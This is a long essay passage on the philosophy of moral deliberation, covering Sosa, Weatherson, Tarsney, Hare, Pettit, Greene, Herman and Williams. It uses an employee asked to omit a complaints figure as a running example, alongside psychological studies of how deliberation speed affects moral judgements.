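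Kornblith's regress does not threaten what Sosa calls animal knowledge, which requires no reflective approval. The dispute is about what the higher grade, reflective knowledge, adds. *Reflection and Agency in Reflective Knowledge* reports that Sosa identifies two benefits of reflection, more coherent beliefs and a greater ability to defend them. The ability to defend a decision helps an employee who has to explain it to an auditor. But the shoppers could defend their choices too, so a ready explanation is weak evidence that someone judged well.

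A better reply is that choosing one's shots need not involve reflection in Kornblith's sense. Sosa allows the assessment of risk to be implicit, and a tennis champion normally attempts shots with a good chance of success as part of playing well. We can measure this skill by the shots she picks, whatever she says about them afterwards. So evidence that people explain their choices badly does not show that they choose badly. The reply does make Sosa's position less attractive to internalists, because one unexamined skill then guides another. That is no disadvantage for someone who only wants to know whether the employee routes requests reliably.

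The timing of the assessment also matters. Sosa says in his 2015 book that an agent's awareness of her chances does not have to be conscious or come before the performance. Buhr and colleagues reply that awareness can hardly guide a performance that is already over. Suppose a man sees a barn, and a day later works out that the light was good enough to trust his eyes. His later thought is a new judgement and does not improve the way he formed the first one. Ford's later reviews of the Pinto likewise could not improve Gioia's decision to file away the first reports, although a good review could have changed how he read the next ones.

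### Ryle's regress and the chess players

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle repeated his argument that intelligent acts cannot all depend on earlier intelligent thought. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, uses a similar regress to show that we can assess things people never decided to do. Suppose an act can be intelligent or stupid only if the person first decided to do it. Decisions can also be intelligent or stupid, so she must first have decided to make that decision, and so on without end. But people do make intelligent chess moves, so the supposition is false.

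He compares two chess players who make the same excellent move. One notices an appealing reply open to her opponent and works out that it would fail. The other doesn't notice the reply and is stumped when her opponent plays it. The first player thought more intelligently, even though both made the same move. A third player, who starts her analysis by considering a recipe for rice pudding, does worse than either. None of them needs to have decided which thoughts would come to mind.

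Another of Weatherson's examples is closer to routing. Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties he attends usually go badly. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says the party will go well. It was smart of her to think of Jack, even though she would have given the same answer otherwise. It would have been stupid to stop to rule out an alien invasion, and an error to worry about a mistaken police raid unless such raids had been happening nearby. Suzy has no time to list every possible complication and decide which ones deserve attention, so she depends on the right ones occurring to her.

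Jason Stanley, a philosopher who argues that skill is a kind of knowledge, denies that calling something to mind can be intelligent or stupid. He says it happens automatically, though it can go well or badly. Weatherson replies that intelligence just is the good operation of the mind. Their disagreement matters little for whether routing is reliable, because on either view people can be better or worse at calling the right things to mind. It matters more for whether anyone deserves blame for failing to notice something.

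Weatherson argues that a skill is a disposition, and a disposition needs nothing else to put it to use. This answers the worry that if using knowledge takes a skill, using the skill must take something further, and so on without end. When somebody strikes a string that is disposed to sound middle C, it sounds middle C. In the same way, a request to leave out a figure can make a careful employee think of the people who rely on the report, without her first deciding to consider them. This stops the regress, but it doesn't show that a disposition is a good one, because a careless employee's disposition to think about something irrelevant would stop it too.

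Weatherson argues that the skill of starting in the right place is distinct from knowing what is relevant. His example is Bob, who is stuck on a puzzle about functions of rational numbers. Bob knows that restating such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers often helps, and he would say so at once if asked, but the idea never occurs to him. Gioia had a similar problem with his values. Reminding people like him of principles they already accept may therefore do little good unless the reminder comes at the right moment.

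The skill can also exist without the knowledge, though Weatherson regards this part of his case as less conclusive. Ross, an economics student, quickly picks a suitable model for an exam question. He thinks such models work because people really are perfectly rational, and that the models would be useless if people weren't. Both beliefs are false, so Weatherson doubts that Ross knows the model is relevant, but still credits him with skill in choosing it. An employee could likewise be good at spotting dangerous omissions but have a mistaken theory of how she does it. Asking her to justify her method would then be a poor way to test whether it works.

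Even highly practised people may direct their attention badly. A chess position usually has fewer than a hundred legal moves, so a player could consider each one briefly, but human players have traditionally concentrated on a few. Computers often found strong moves that surprised them, and Weatherson takes this as a sign that the players may have been ignoring some moves too readily. Chess players at least learn whether they won or lost, while most people get much less feedback on the ethical questions they ignore.

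### When the norms are uncertain too

The employee may also be unsure which moral principles are correct. Suppose she is 60% confident in a view on which trimming reports is a harmless custom and deleting the figure is 1 unit better than keeping it. She is 40% confident in a view on which withholding information from people who rely on it is a serious wrong and deleting the figure is 10 units worse. If she follows the more probable view, she deletes the figure. If she weighs the views by their probabilities, deleting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 relative to keeping it, so she keeps it. She may not know which of these two rules to follow, and then she seems to need another rule to choose between them.

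Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that some norm must bind people whatever they believe about it. He calls this externalism about norms, and he counts Lin's appeal to adaptive rationality as another form of it. Internalists hold that a norm applies to someone only if she is confident enough in it. Tarsney tests this view on an imaginary agent who can reason instantly and without effort but has no special insight into ethics. If internalism is right and she is unsure about a norm, she can act on it only if a higher norm permits this given her uncertainty. But she ought to be at least slightly unsure at every level, because basic normative questions are hard. She would then never be rationally permitted to do anything, a conclusion Tarsney thinks we should reject.

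He also gives a shorter argument, which applies to ordinary people as much as to ideal reasoners. Suppose a rational requirement applied only to people who thought it at least 50% likely to apply to them. Someone who thought it 47% likely could then conclude that it certainly did not apply to her, which seems a suspicious way to reach certainty. And if her beliefs about rationality made themselves true, it would be hard to say what they were about.

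The norm that Tarsney applies to people whether or not they believe it is the enkratic principle, which tells them to act on their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. The usual version says that a person must do whatever she believes she ought to do. This is too crude for someone who is uncertain, like the employee, who thinks it more likely than not that she ought to delete the figure. Tarsney therefore adopts a version that requires the option with the highest expected value, which depends on how likely each reason is to be genuine and how strong it would be if it were. He uses this version partly because it is familiar, and says he leans towards a different one. On either version, what is rational for the employee depends on her beliefs about morality but not on her beliefs about rationality, so the regress stops at the second level.

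One could stop it a level earlier by saying that she should follow the correct moral theory, whatever she believes. Tarsney rejects this because of an example by Podgorski. A safe option is worth 0. A risky option has two equally likely outcomes, and two equally likely moral theories disagree about which outcome is worth 1 and which is worth −2. On either theory, the risky option is worth −0.5 on average, so a person who followed the correct theory would choose the safe option. But suppose she knows that the outcome will be whichever one the correct theory values at 1. The risky option is then certain to be better, so following the correct theory in this way would require her to choose the option she knows is worse.

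Tarsney's ideal agent never has to ration her thinking, so his result does not directly determine when a person should stop. He extends externalism to people because he thinks it would be odd for limited agents to face heavier demands than unlimited ones. So a sound standard for acting under moral uncertainty could bind the employee even if she has not confirmed that it is sound. But the enkratic principle starts from the reasons she believes she has, so if it never occurs to her that the figure matters to anyone, she satisfies the principle by deleting the figure.

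### Uncertainty that settles by itself

Trammell shows that under some conditions the regress needs no norm that is exempt from doubt, because the levels converge. At each level, the agent must take only finitely many theories seriously. Each theory must assign every option a value on a common scale that measures how much better one option is than another. When the values from the level below differ, each theory must also compromise by assigning a value strictly between the lowest and the highest. If the agent also considers the same theories at every level, and small changes in a theory's inputs produce only small changes in its output, the values converge over levels one, two, three and so on. Otherwise the series may have to continue beyond these infinitely many levels, as Lipman's does.

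Suppose the employee considers asking her manager why the figure should go. Asking is worth 12 on one moral view and 0 on another, and she finds the two views equally likely. She is also evenly split, at every level, between two rules for handling disagreement. The averaging rule takes the average value, and the cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest value. In the first round, the averaging rule gives 6 and the cautious rule gives 3. In the second, she applies both rules to 6 and 3 and gets 4.5 and 3.75.

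| Round | Highest value | Lowest value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral views | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.125 | 3.94 | 0.19 |

The values approach 4. If staying silent is worth 3.5 on every view, both rules favour asking from the second round on, and the employee can stop there without learning which rule is right. If silence is worth exactly 4, asking and staying silent are equally good, but the rules don't agree on this after any finite number of rounds.

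The requirement to compromise is demanding. Suppose she gives 99% of her confidence to the averaging rule and 1% to a rule that always takes the worst case. The averaging rule then gives 6, 5.94, 5.88 and so on. The value takes about seventy rounds to halve, but it eventually approaches 0, so a rule she considers almost certainly wrong determines the result. If she also gives some weight to a rule that always takes the best case, the gap never closes. Tarsney adds that many moral theories do not value options on such a scale, and that following the most probable theory is not a compromise. He concludes that convergence is not a general solution. It is also little help to someone with only a minute to decide, since each round takes thought.

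### Justified without being able to tell

If externalism is right, the employee can be justified in relying on a quick judgement she has not checked, as long as her sense of which requests are harmless is reliable enough for the stakes. She does not have to prove that it is reliable first, so she avoids the regress that such a proof would start. The same holds for a slow evaluation, which also relies on memory and reasoning that she cannot check all at once.

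But she may be unable to tell that she meets this condition. In one of Sosa's examples, which Buhr and colleagues discuss, a pilot called Simone has trained in a combat simulator and doesn't know whether she is in it or in a real jet. If the jet is real, her skill may be bringing down real targets, but she can't tell that from how things seem to her. The employee may also be unable to tell which kind of office she is in.

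Her confidence does not settle the question either. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, whose view Tarsney discusses, distinguishes feeling lost from the mild uncertainty we have about anything we wouldn't bet our lives on. Sepielli can simply play a chord on a guitar, but on a banjo he has to try. He grants that not feeling lost explains how we manage to act, but does not show that we are right to act. Someone who has cut figures from reports for years may feel as sure as Sepielli does on the guitar. But he can hear a wrong note, and she may never learn what effect leaving out a figure had.

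## Hare and Greene on when to stop trusting moral intuition

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, divided moral thinking into two levels and asked when a person should use each. His fullest account is the book *Moral Thinking* (1981), but he had already set out the main ideas in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978). There he imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. He thinks he ought to keep his promise and ought to show his friend round, but he can't do both.

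### The archangel and the prole

At the intuitive level, people evaluate situations quickly by applying fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not lying, that they have absorbed from their upbringing and earlier decisions. Hare argues that these principles have to be simple because people can't learn ones that are too complex, and because a principle helps in new situations only if it picks out a few important features that many situations share. Someone who didn't apply such principles by habit would be like a driver who has forgotten how to drive and has to work out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

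Hare thinks these principles should be firmer than rules of thumb, so that a well-brought-up person feels uneasy about breaking one even when she is right to. He imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. He is sure he ought to lie to the guards, but he feels guilty when he does, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. Guilt is therefore an imperfect sign that a decision needs slower thought. A person may feel it because she has overlooked something, or only because she is breaking a good rule for a good reason.

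At the critical level, a person sets her moral intuitions aside and looks for a judgement she could accept for every situation exactly like this one, including those where she is one of the other people affected. Hare would have to consider the afternoon as his children, his friend and his friend's wife would experience it. He argues that the only judgement a person can accept from all these positions is the one that does the best, all in all, for everyone, which is also what a utilitarian would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* reports that many readers doubted that the logic of moral words could commit anyone to so definite a theory. The division into levels doesn't depend on that argument, though, and Hare says a follower of Kant could adopt it too.

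Hare describes two imaginary extremes. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He can take in a new situation at once, with all the consequences of each option, so he never needs intuition. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically even when he has plenty of time, and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone resembles both to some degree, which varies over time. For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would choose, while the rational act for a human being is, roughly, the one most likely to be right.

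### Choosing a level

Hare says that when a person should think like an archangel depends on how much they resemble one, either in general or on that occasion. He concludes that philosophy can't settle the matter, and that people have to know themselves to tell how far they can trust their own reasoning.

But he also says it depends on the powers of thought and character that each person *thinks* she has. This is a different standard, and the difference is the one that divides externalists from internalists. Suppose an employee believes she is impartial but usually favours herself. She should stay with her intuitions if the standard is the powers she actually has, but she may reason her way past them if it is the powers she thinks she has.

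Hare thinks critical thinking is dangerous in several ways. People under stress have no time for it, and they seldom know enough about the consequences. They also "cook" it to suit themselves. Someone who could lie her way out of trouble will easily persuade herself that the lie does her a lot of good and hardly harms anyone, when its indirect harms outweigh the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up. This might do more good than a flat ban if everybody applied it correctly. But a would-be Don Juan will convince himself that the marriage is breaking up, so people may do better to accept the flat ban.

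These dangers support relying on principles that somebody chose carefully beforehand, not on whatever feels natural. The employee's thought that managers trim reports all the time doesn't qualify, because she picked it up in the office and nobody selected it for its good effects. It also happens to favour the easier course. A principle against misleading people who rely on her is much closer to what Hare has in mind. To follow his advice, she has to know which of her intuitions deserve trust.

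*Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book that defends Hare's approach, lists the occasions for critical thinking: new cases that the rules don't cover, conflicts between rules, and the assessment of the rules themselves. A conflict is the easiest of these to notice, but only if both rules come to mind. If the employee thinks only of doing what her manager reasonably asks, she won't notice a conflict. Gioia had the same difficulty with the Pinto reports, which he compared with only one standard. Hare concedes that a learned principle can be wrong for a new situation even when no other principle conflicts with it, and he calls it intellectual sloth to pretend otherwise.

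McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, makes the opposite complaint, that rules conflict so often that Hare's agents would need critical thinking all the time. Following the philosopher J. O. Urmson, he suggests that people usually handle something like the picnic by weighing several considerations, none of them decisive. This is more flexible than applying a rule and much less work than calculating what is best for everyone. If McDonough is right, conflict between rules is a poor trigger for critical thinking, because agents would use it when they don't need to, as with the picnic, and fail to use it when the second rule never comes to mind.

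On Hare's account, a person can choose between intuitive and critical thinking only by using one of them, a problem that any routing decision shares. Hare himself says that using intuition to check intuition is viciously circular. If she uses critical thinking to choose, she is already thinking critically and faces the dangers that were supposed to keep her from doing so. For example, a person who wants to break a rule is likely to conclude that her case is exceptional.

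Hare can reply that the employee should settle the matter in advance. A passage quoted in *Two level utilitarianism* (2019), an online discussion, describes how critical thinking could lead people to train themselves in "metaprinciples" about when to reason and when to follow their rules without question. These would vary with how well each person reasons. When a request arrives, the employee chooses a level by trained intuition, but she or somebody she trusts has already examined that intuition at leisure. This avoids the circle. Like a policy that a designer sets in advance, it also ends the regress for her but leaves her dependent on the earlier thinking.

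Hare judges a principle by how well it works across the cases that people actually meet. He compares following a principle to wearing a seat belt, which is rational if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. An invented example applies this test to a metaprinciple. Suppose the employee's rule gives the right answer to 95 requests out of 100. Her metaprinciple is to think critically only when a request strikes her as exceptional, which happens with 4 of the 5 real exceptions and 10 of the ordinary requests. She follows her rule in the other 86 cases and is right in 85 of them. The total number she gets right then depends on how well she reasons about the 14 requests that struck her as exceptional.

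| Policy | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 95 |
| Think about apparent exceptions, with 90% accuracy | 97.6 |
| Think about apparent exceptions, with 60% accuracy | 93.4 |
| Think about every request, with 90% accuracy | 90 |

The employee does better by thinking about apparent exceptions than by always following the rule only if her reasoning is right more than about 71% of the time. That threshold treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a real exception is ten times as bad as breaking the rule in an ordinary case, the threshold falls to 20%. If breaking the rule wrongly is ten times as bad, it rises to about 96%. So Hare's caution makes most sense where wrongly breaking a rule does serious damage, as may be true of the rule against lying. The employee still has to know whether her reasoning is accurate enough, and if she slants it in her own favour,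 she will probably overestimate its accuracy.

### Railton's disposition and Pettit's guard

Two other philosophers try to show how a moral standard can control what people do even if they don't consult it each time. Both are consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counted impartially. Their critics say a consequentialist would have to calculate the general good before helping a friend, and so would hardly be a friend.

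Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, responds to the worry that this estrangement makes consequentialism defeat itself. He describes a "sophisticated consequentialist" who, as *The Alienation Objection* explains, can adopt motives other than promoting the general good. She visits a friend because she is fond of him. Her commitment to good consequences is a background disposition to change how she lives if she comes to think she can't defend it morally. She doesn't need to decide before each visit whether to consult the consequentialist standard, so no regress starts.

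Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that this doesn't remove the estrangement. The conditions under which someone would give up a relationship help determine whether it is a friendship, whatever her motives are from day to day. This objection has less force at work, where a manager has no claim to an employee's cooperation once she finds out that a request is indecent. The employee's difficulty is that her way of working may have become indefensible without her suspecting it. The background standard can correct her only after something else has made her doubt what she is doing.

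Philip Pettit's *A Morality Fit for Humans* (2023) describes how a person might notice when a situation needs moral thought. Pettit imagines being in charge of a door that nobody is supposed to use. He could watch it all day, but he could also read a book, provided that anyone who tries to come in will make a noise that alerts him and that he is ready to act. Pettit calls this virtual or standby control. In the same way, he would agree at once to help a friend move out of an apartment, but if the friend asked for help moving a body, a warning light would go on and he would start thinking about whether helping was wrong.

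Bernard Williams objected that people who follow such habits must still watch for exceptions. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, replies that people can act when there is no warning without checking that there is none. The guard doesn't have to decide every minute whether to look up from his book. This answers the regress well, because the warning reaches him without his first deciding to look for it.

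A guard who reads until he hears the door controls who comes in only if the door is noisy. If somebody oils the hinges, he loses that control without noticing. His control depends on a fact about the door that he isn't checking, as an externalist would allow. Requests also vary in how much warning they give. A request to move a body gives about as much warning as a request can, while a request to leave one number out of a quarterly report gives little.

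Pettit's two papers give different impressions of how hard it is to notice the warnings. In the earlier one, he says it takes only a little sensitivity. In the later one, he says people can be sure of noticing warnings only if they are sensitive to the full range of things that matter, and he compares this to Aristotle's idea that a person needs all the virtues to have any one of them properly. The later standard fits the employee better. If she is loyal and hard-working but seldom thinks about customers, she will get warnings about disloyalty and laziness but none about customers, and being more alert in general won't help her much.

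A rule set in advance could also alert people to situations that need more thought. The employee's office could require a written reason for leaving out any figure about complaints, so that the request would no longer look like routine trimming. Somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, preferably in what Hare, as McDonough reports, called a "cool hour". The rule helps only with the cases it covers, so whoever writes it has to guess where trouble will come from.

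### Greene's camera

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, gives a more general rule for when to distrust intuition. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, for portraits or landscapes, and a manual mode. Gut reactions are like the automatic settings, efficient but inflexible, while conscious, explicit reasoning is like the manual mode, flexible but inefficient. A photographer needs both and has to know when to switch between them.

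Greene's rule for when to switch from intuition to reasoning is his 2014 "No Cognitive Miracles Principle". *Cognitive Miracles* quotes his argument that fast processes need information to work well, and that he knows of only three sources for it: genes, culture and personal experience. If none of these has prepared someone for a problem, it would be a miracle if her instincts about it were reliably good, so she should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on controlled reasoning. Greene's wider theory, which links the two modes to different kinds of moral judgement, is controversial, and Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected it on empirical grounds. The principle could be true even if the theory is wrong, because it needs only the weaker claim that quick verdicts are no better than the experience behind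 them.

Butterfill's notes add a reason why the experience matters. Any process of inference has to trade accuracy against speed, and a simpler model is one way to gain speed. For example, a person can predict a thrown object's path much more quickly if she ignores friction and air resistance. The simpler model is accurate only when the factors it leaves out make little difference.

### A familiar-looking problem that isn't

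Greene calls a problem "unfamiliar" if it is one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". So a problem can be unfamiliar to somebody who meets it every week, if she has learned nothing from it, and familiar to somebody who has never met it. For example, people easily follow the first cartoon they see, although their ancestors saw few flat moving drawings, because the principles by which they perceive ordinary moving objects also apply to cartoons.

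The employee's request is unfamiliar in Greene's sense, even though she has handled many like it. Suppose that she has cut 300 figures from reports over the years, and that 4% of those cuts, or 12, misled somebody about something important. She heard about none of them, because readers who don't know that a figure is missing don't complain about it. Her personal experience is therefore almost no help in judging whether a cut will mislead, because it doesn't include the results. Evolution can't have prepared her for regional complaint statistics. Her office culture has taught her how to handle such requests, but the people who passed it on had no better feedback than she has.

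Greene (2017) adds that good moral intuitions need training aligned with the right values, as well as representative data. This makes her position worse, because the feedback she does get comes from her manager, who is pleased when a report is short and raises no questions. After three hundred rounds of this feedback, she may have an excellent intuition for what pleases managers, and it may feel to her the same as an intuition for what is harmless.

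She could hardly recognise any of this at a glance. A fast sense that a problem is familiar is itself a product of genes, culture and experience. People get little feedback on whether their experience of a moral problem was adequate, so by Greene's own principle it would be something of a miracle if that sense were reliable in ethics. She could examine her experience slowly, as in the last two paragraphs, but that takes time, and she would need a reason to do it for this request and not the other 300.

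The answer also depends on how she describes the request. If she describes it as "shortening a report", she has done it hundreds of times, but if she describes it as "removing the only sign of a dangerous product", she has never done it. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, and this dependence on description is one reason to share the doubt. Choosing the description that matters already takes some moral judgement. Deciding whether her experience is "adequate" takes judgement too, because experience that is adequate for deciding about a typing error may not be for deciding about a fire.

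Switching to manual mode may not be enough either. In the slides *What Is the Role of Fast Processes In Not-Justified-Inferentially Judgements?*, Butterfill points out that physicists in the Aristotelian tradition thought very slowly about objects thrown straight up and still reached conclusions that reflected their fast impressions. People untrained in physics often predict that an object will keep moving in a spiral, although they can never have seen this happen. Fast processes make things appear a certain way, and slow reasoning starts from that appearance. If the missing figure looks unimportant to the employee, she could think for an hour about loyalty, honesty and the length of reports and never question that first impression. Slow reasoning would help her more if she first found out a fact she doesn't have, such as what the complaints were about.

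### Disagreement as a second signal

Greene's other signal is disagreement about what to do among people who know the facts. As *Cognitive Miracles* explains, such people probably have conflicting intuitions, so at least one side's automatic settings must be wrong. He thinks both sides should distrust their intuitions unless there is a reliable way to tell whose are wrong.

This partly avoids the difficulty, because a colleague can object even when habit has made the request seem routine to the employee.

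But disagreement can warn her only if somebody disagrees. The customers and the readers of the report can't object, because they don't know about the request. At Ford, everyone voted against recommending a recall of the Pinto, so Gioia's department got no warning when it needed one.

How much she learns from an answer depends on whom she asks. Suppose that leaving out the figure would be a mistake in 4% of such requests. A colleague who deals with customers objects to 60% of the mistakes, while a colleague trained by the same manager objects to 12%. Both object to 10% of the harmless omissions.

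| Who is asked | Chance of a mistake if she objects | Chance of a mistake if she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague who deals with customers | 20% | 1.8% |
| Colleague trained by the same manager | 4.8% | 3.9% |

When the first colleague objects, a mistake is five times as likely as it was before, which is a good reason to stop and think. The second colleague's answer barely changes that likelihood. Even the first colleague is wrong four times out of five when she objects, and a mistake is still possible when she agrees.

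Meeting Greene's condition that both sides know the facts also takes work. If the colleague objects because she believes the complaints concern a fire, and the employee believes they concern late deliveries, they may have the same moral intuitions and only need to look at the file. Finding out whether they disagree about the facts or about morals is part of a slow evaluation. The employee could still treat any objection as a reason to look more closely, which takes less effort than distrusting her intuitions in general. But she will only hear an objection if she mentions the request to somebody, and people don't usually ask for a second opinion about something that seems routine. She would need a habit of asking, even about requests that don't worry her, and of including people outside her office.

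## Whether deciding to deliberate is itself a moral act

Hare and Greene think the choice between quick and slow judgement matters because it affects how often people reach the right verdict. Other moral philosophers think an agent can go wrong in the choice itself, even if her verdict turns out to be right. She may fail to see that there is anything to think about, or she may stop to think when a decent person would simply have acted.

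### Herman on seeing that an act needs testing

Immanuel Kant's best-known test of an act is whether the agent could will that everyone act on its maxim, a statement of what she proposes to do and why. One of his examples is a man who wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. His maxim fails the test because if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises.

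In her 1985 article *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman points out that this man already suspects a false promise is wrong before he applies the test, which is why he applies it. The suspicion can't have come from the test, because the test works only on maxims that somebody brings to it.

The result also depends on how the agent describes her action in the maxim, as it does with Greene's test of familiarity. The employee's plan would probably pass if described as shortening a report, but not if described as keeping readers from learning about complaints. She can't test every description of everything she does, so something has to pick out the ones that need testing.

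Herman answers that people learn what she calls rules of moral salience. These shape how a person perceives a situation, so that she notices at once that someone is in need or that a plan involves deceiving somebody. In effect, the rules pick out which situations need moral deliberation, without determining what she should do. Under the rule about deception, for example, a lie needs a justification, and she then uses Kant's test to decide whether this particular lie has one.

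People learn these rules in childhood, mostly from those who bring them up, but they learn table manners from the same people, so this can't be what makes the rules moral. Herman holds that they are moral because they spell out, for life in a particular society, Kant's idea that persons matter in their own right and not just for their usefulness. Societies differ over what counts as an insult or which needs call for help, so their rules can differ too. But each rule has to fit Kant's idea, so people can use that idea to correct it. In a slave-owning society, for example, cheating a slave may not strike anyone as cheating. Its rules misapply Kant's idea because they leave out some of the persons it covers.

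Correcting a rule is harder in practice. A person whose rules leave something out doesn't notice the gap, so she never thinks to apply Kant's test. She needs someone else to protest, or a case that disturbs her despite her rules. Some Kantians give single cases a larger role than Herman does, and hold that a striking one can change what a person finds salient and eventually her principles. The burned Pinto at the Ford depot revolted Gioia, and he sent the case for review, but he didn't change his criterion for a recall.

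Herman's account suggests that criterion was wrong because frequency and traceable cause have little to do with what Ford owed the people in its cars. Still, a rule with no moral content can sometimes work. The requirement to give a written reason for dropping a complaints figure would stop the employee even if she saw it only as paperwork. The person who wrote the requirement would then have supplied the moral perception.

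In the Stanford lectures *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares moral competence to literacy. A morally literate person notices that a plan is deceptive without deciding to, just as a literate driver reads a stop sign without deciding to. If this is right, the first step in judging how much ethical thought a situation needs is often not an act. Moral assessment should then focus on the sensitivity behind that step, which takes years to form and can't come from a single decision.

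### One thought too many

Herman is concerned with people who fail to see a moral question, whereas Bernard Williams worried more about people who raise one where they shouldn't. Williams studied under Hare at Oxford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he and his friends used mischievous "combined tactics" against Hare in tutorials.

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams discusses an example from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Fried had looked for a justification that would allow the man to prefer her. Williams replies that the man should be moved simply by the thought that it is his wife. If he also has to think that saving one's wife is permissible in situations of this kind, he has "one thought too many". He may still reach her in time, so any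 fault lies entirely in his having stopped to ask.

So far, a false alarm, meaning a needless slow evaluation, has counted only as wasted time. On Williams's view, it can also wrong someone by treating as open a question she was entitled to regard as settled. If twenty minutes of thought would otherwise have a net value of 5, but deliberating does 6 units of damage to a friendship, the thinking is not worth doing.

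Herman replied in *Integrity and Impartiality* (1983) that a sense of duty can limit what a person does without being what moves her to do it. The husband dives in because he loves his wife, but he would stop if he could reach her only by taking a life jacket from a child. He isn't thinking about whether the dive is permissible, though he is disposed to ask when the situation calls for it. Railton's background disposition and Pettit's guard play the same role for consequentialists. Williams's example therefore counts against thinking about permissibility at that moment, but is compatible with being ready to do so.

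A drawback of the reply is that such a disposition is hard to detect. A husband who would take the child's life jacket also dives in thinking only of his wife. On an ordinary day he thinks and acts just like a husband who would not take it, and the two differ only when there is a life jacket to take. An employee who refuses or agrees without hesitation is similarly hard to judge, since her quickness may come from a good sense of which requests are harmless or from having no such sense.

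Susan Wolf, in a 2012 essay titled after Williams's phrase, thinks his complaint is about more than timing. The usual reply is that the husband can work out what morality permits at a calmer moment. But a wife who learned that he had spent a quiet evening deciding whether he was permitted to save her could feel that he was holding something back. If Wolf is right, policies made in advance would also offend, at least in marriages and close friendships. Applying this to the life jacket seems a stretch, though, because few people would think less of a husband who had decided never to drown a child for his wife's sake.

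The employee's manager can expect her to cooperate, but he isn't entitled to such complete trust that she never wonders why he wants a figure removed.

### What observers praise

Williams relied on his readers' reaction to one story, and psychologists have since measured reactions of this kind. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In some versions he had to choose whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets money against something people hold sacred. In other versions he faced a tragic trade-off, with one liver and two dying boys. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. Readers rated him on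 several scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of moral outrage from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Deliberation made Robert look worse when money was involved and better when it wasn't. This reversal is large, as the reported F value implies that it accounts for about 20% of the variation in outrage that the other factors leave unexplained. When money was involved, deliberation counted against Robert even if he did what most readers thought right. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose to save Johnny, but about 3.4 when he agonised first. Because the researchers varied speed and difficulty together, readers may have objected to his finding the choice hard rather than to the time he spent on it.

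Contemplating such a trade-off also seems to affect the person who does it. In another experiment, the same team asked 127 students from campus political groups whether they would volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing after reading a list of taboo trades (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than before (4.35 and 4.48). They may have felt tainted and wanted to reaffirm their values, though the researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that the list made the threat look more real.

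Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, tested speed more directly. They told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate only after long and careful deliberation. Readers thought Justin had the better character when both men handed the wallet in, and the worse character when both kept the money. In each case, the average gap between readers' judgements of the two men was about one standard deviation of that gap across readers.

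The second experiment asked 553 students to judge a less obvious choice. Pamela, a struggling mother, is suspicious of her wealthy employer's interest in her son. He offers to triple her salary if he can adopt the boy. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted after three seconds than after three days, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They gave her more credit for refusing in three seconds, but that difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The students took speed as a sign of certainty and certainty as a sign of her motives, since taking longer to refuse presumably meant she wanted the money more.

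The two studies agree that a slow choice of the right option earns less credit when the alternative is shameful, though the evidence for this is weak in Pamela's case. They disagree about slow wrongdoing. Pamela's three days of thought counted in her favour when she gave up her son, but Tetlock's readers wanted to punish Robert most when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. Both stories set a child's welfare against money, so the kind of trade-off can't explain the difference. Perhaps readers see long thought as a struggle of conscience in a poor mother and as calculation in an administrator.

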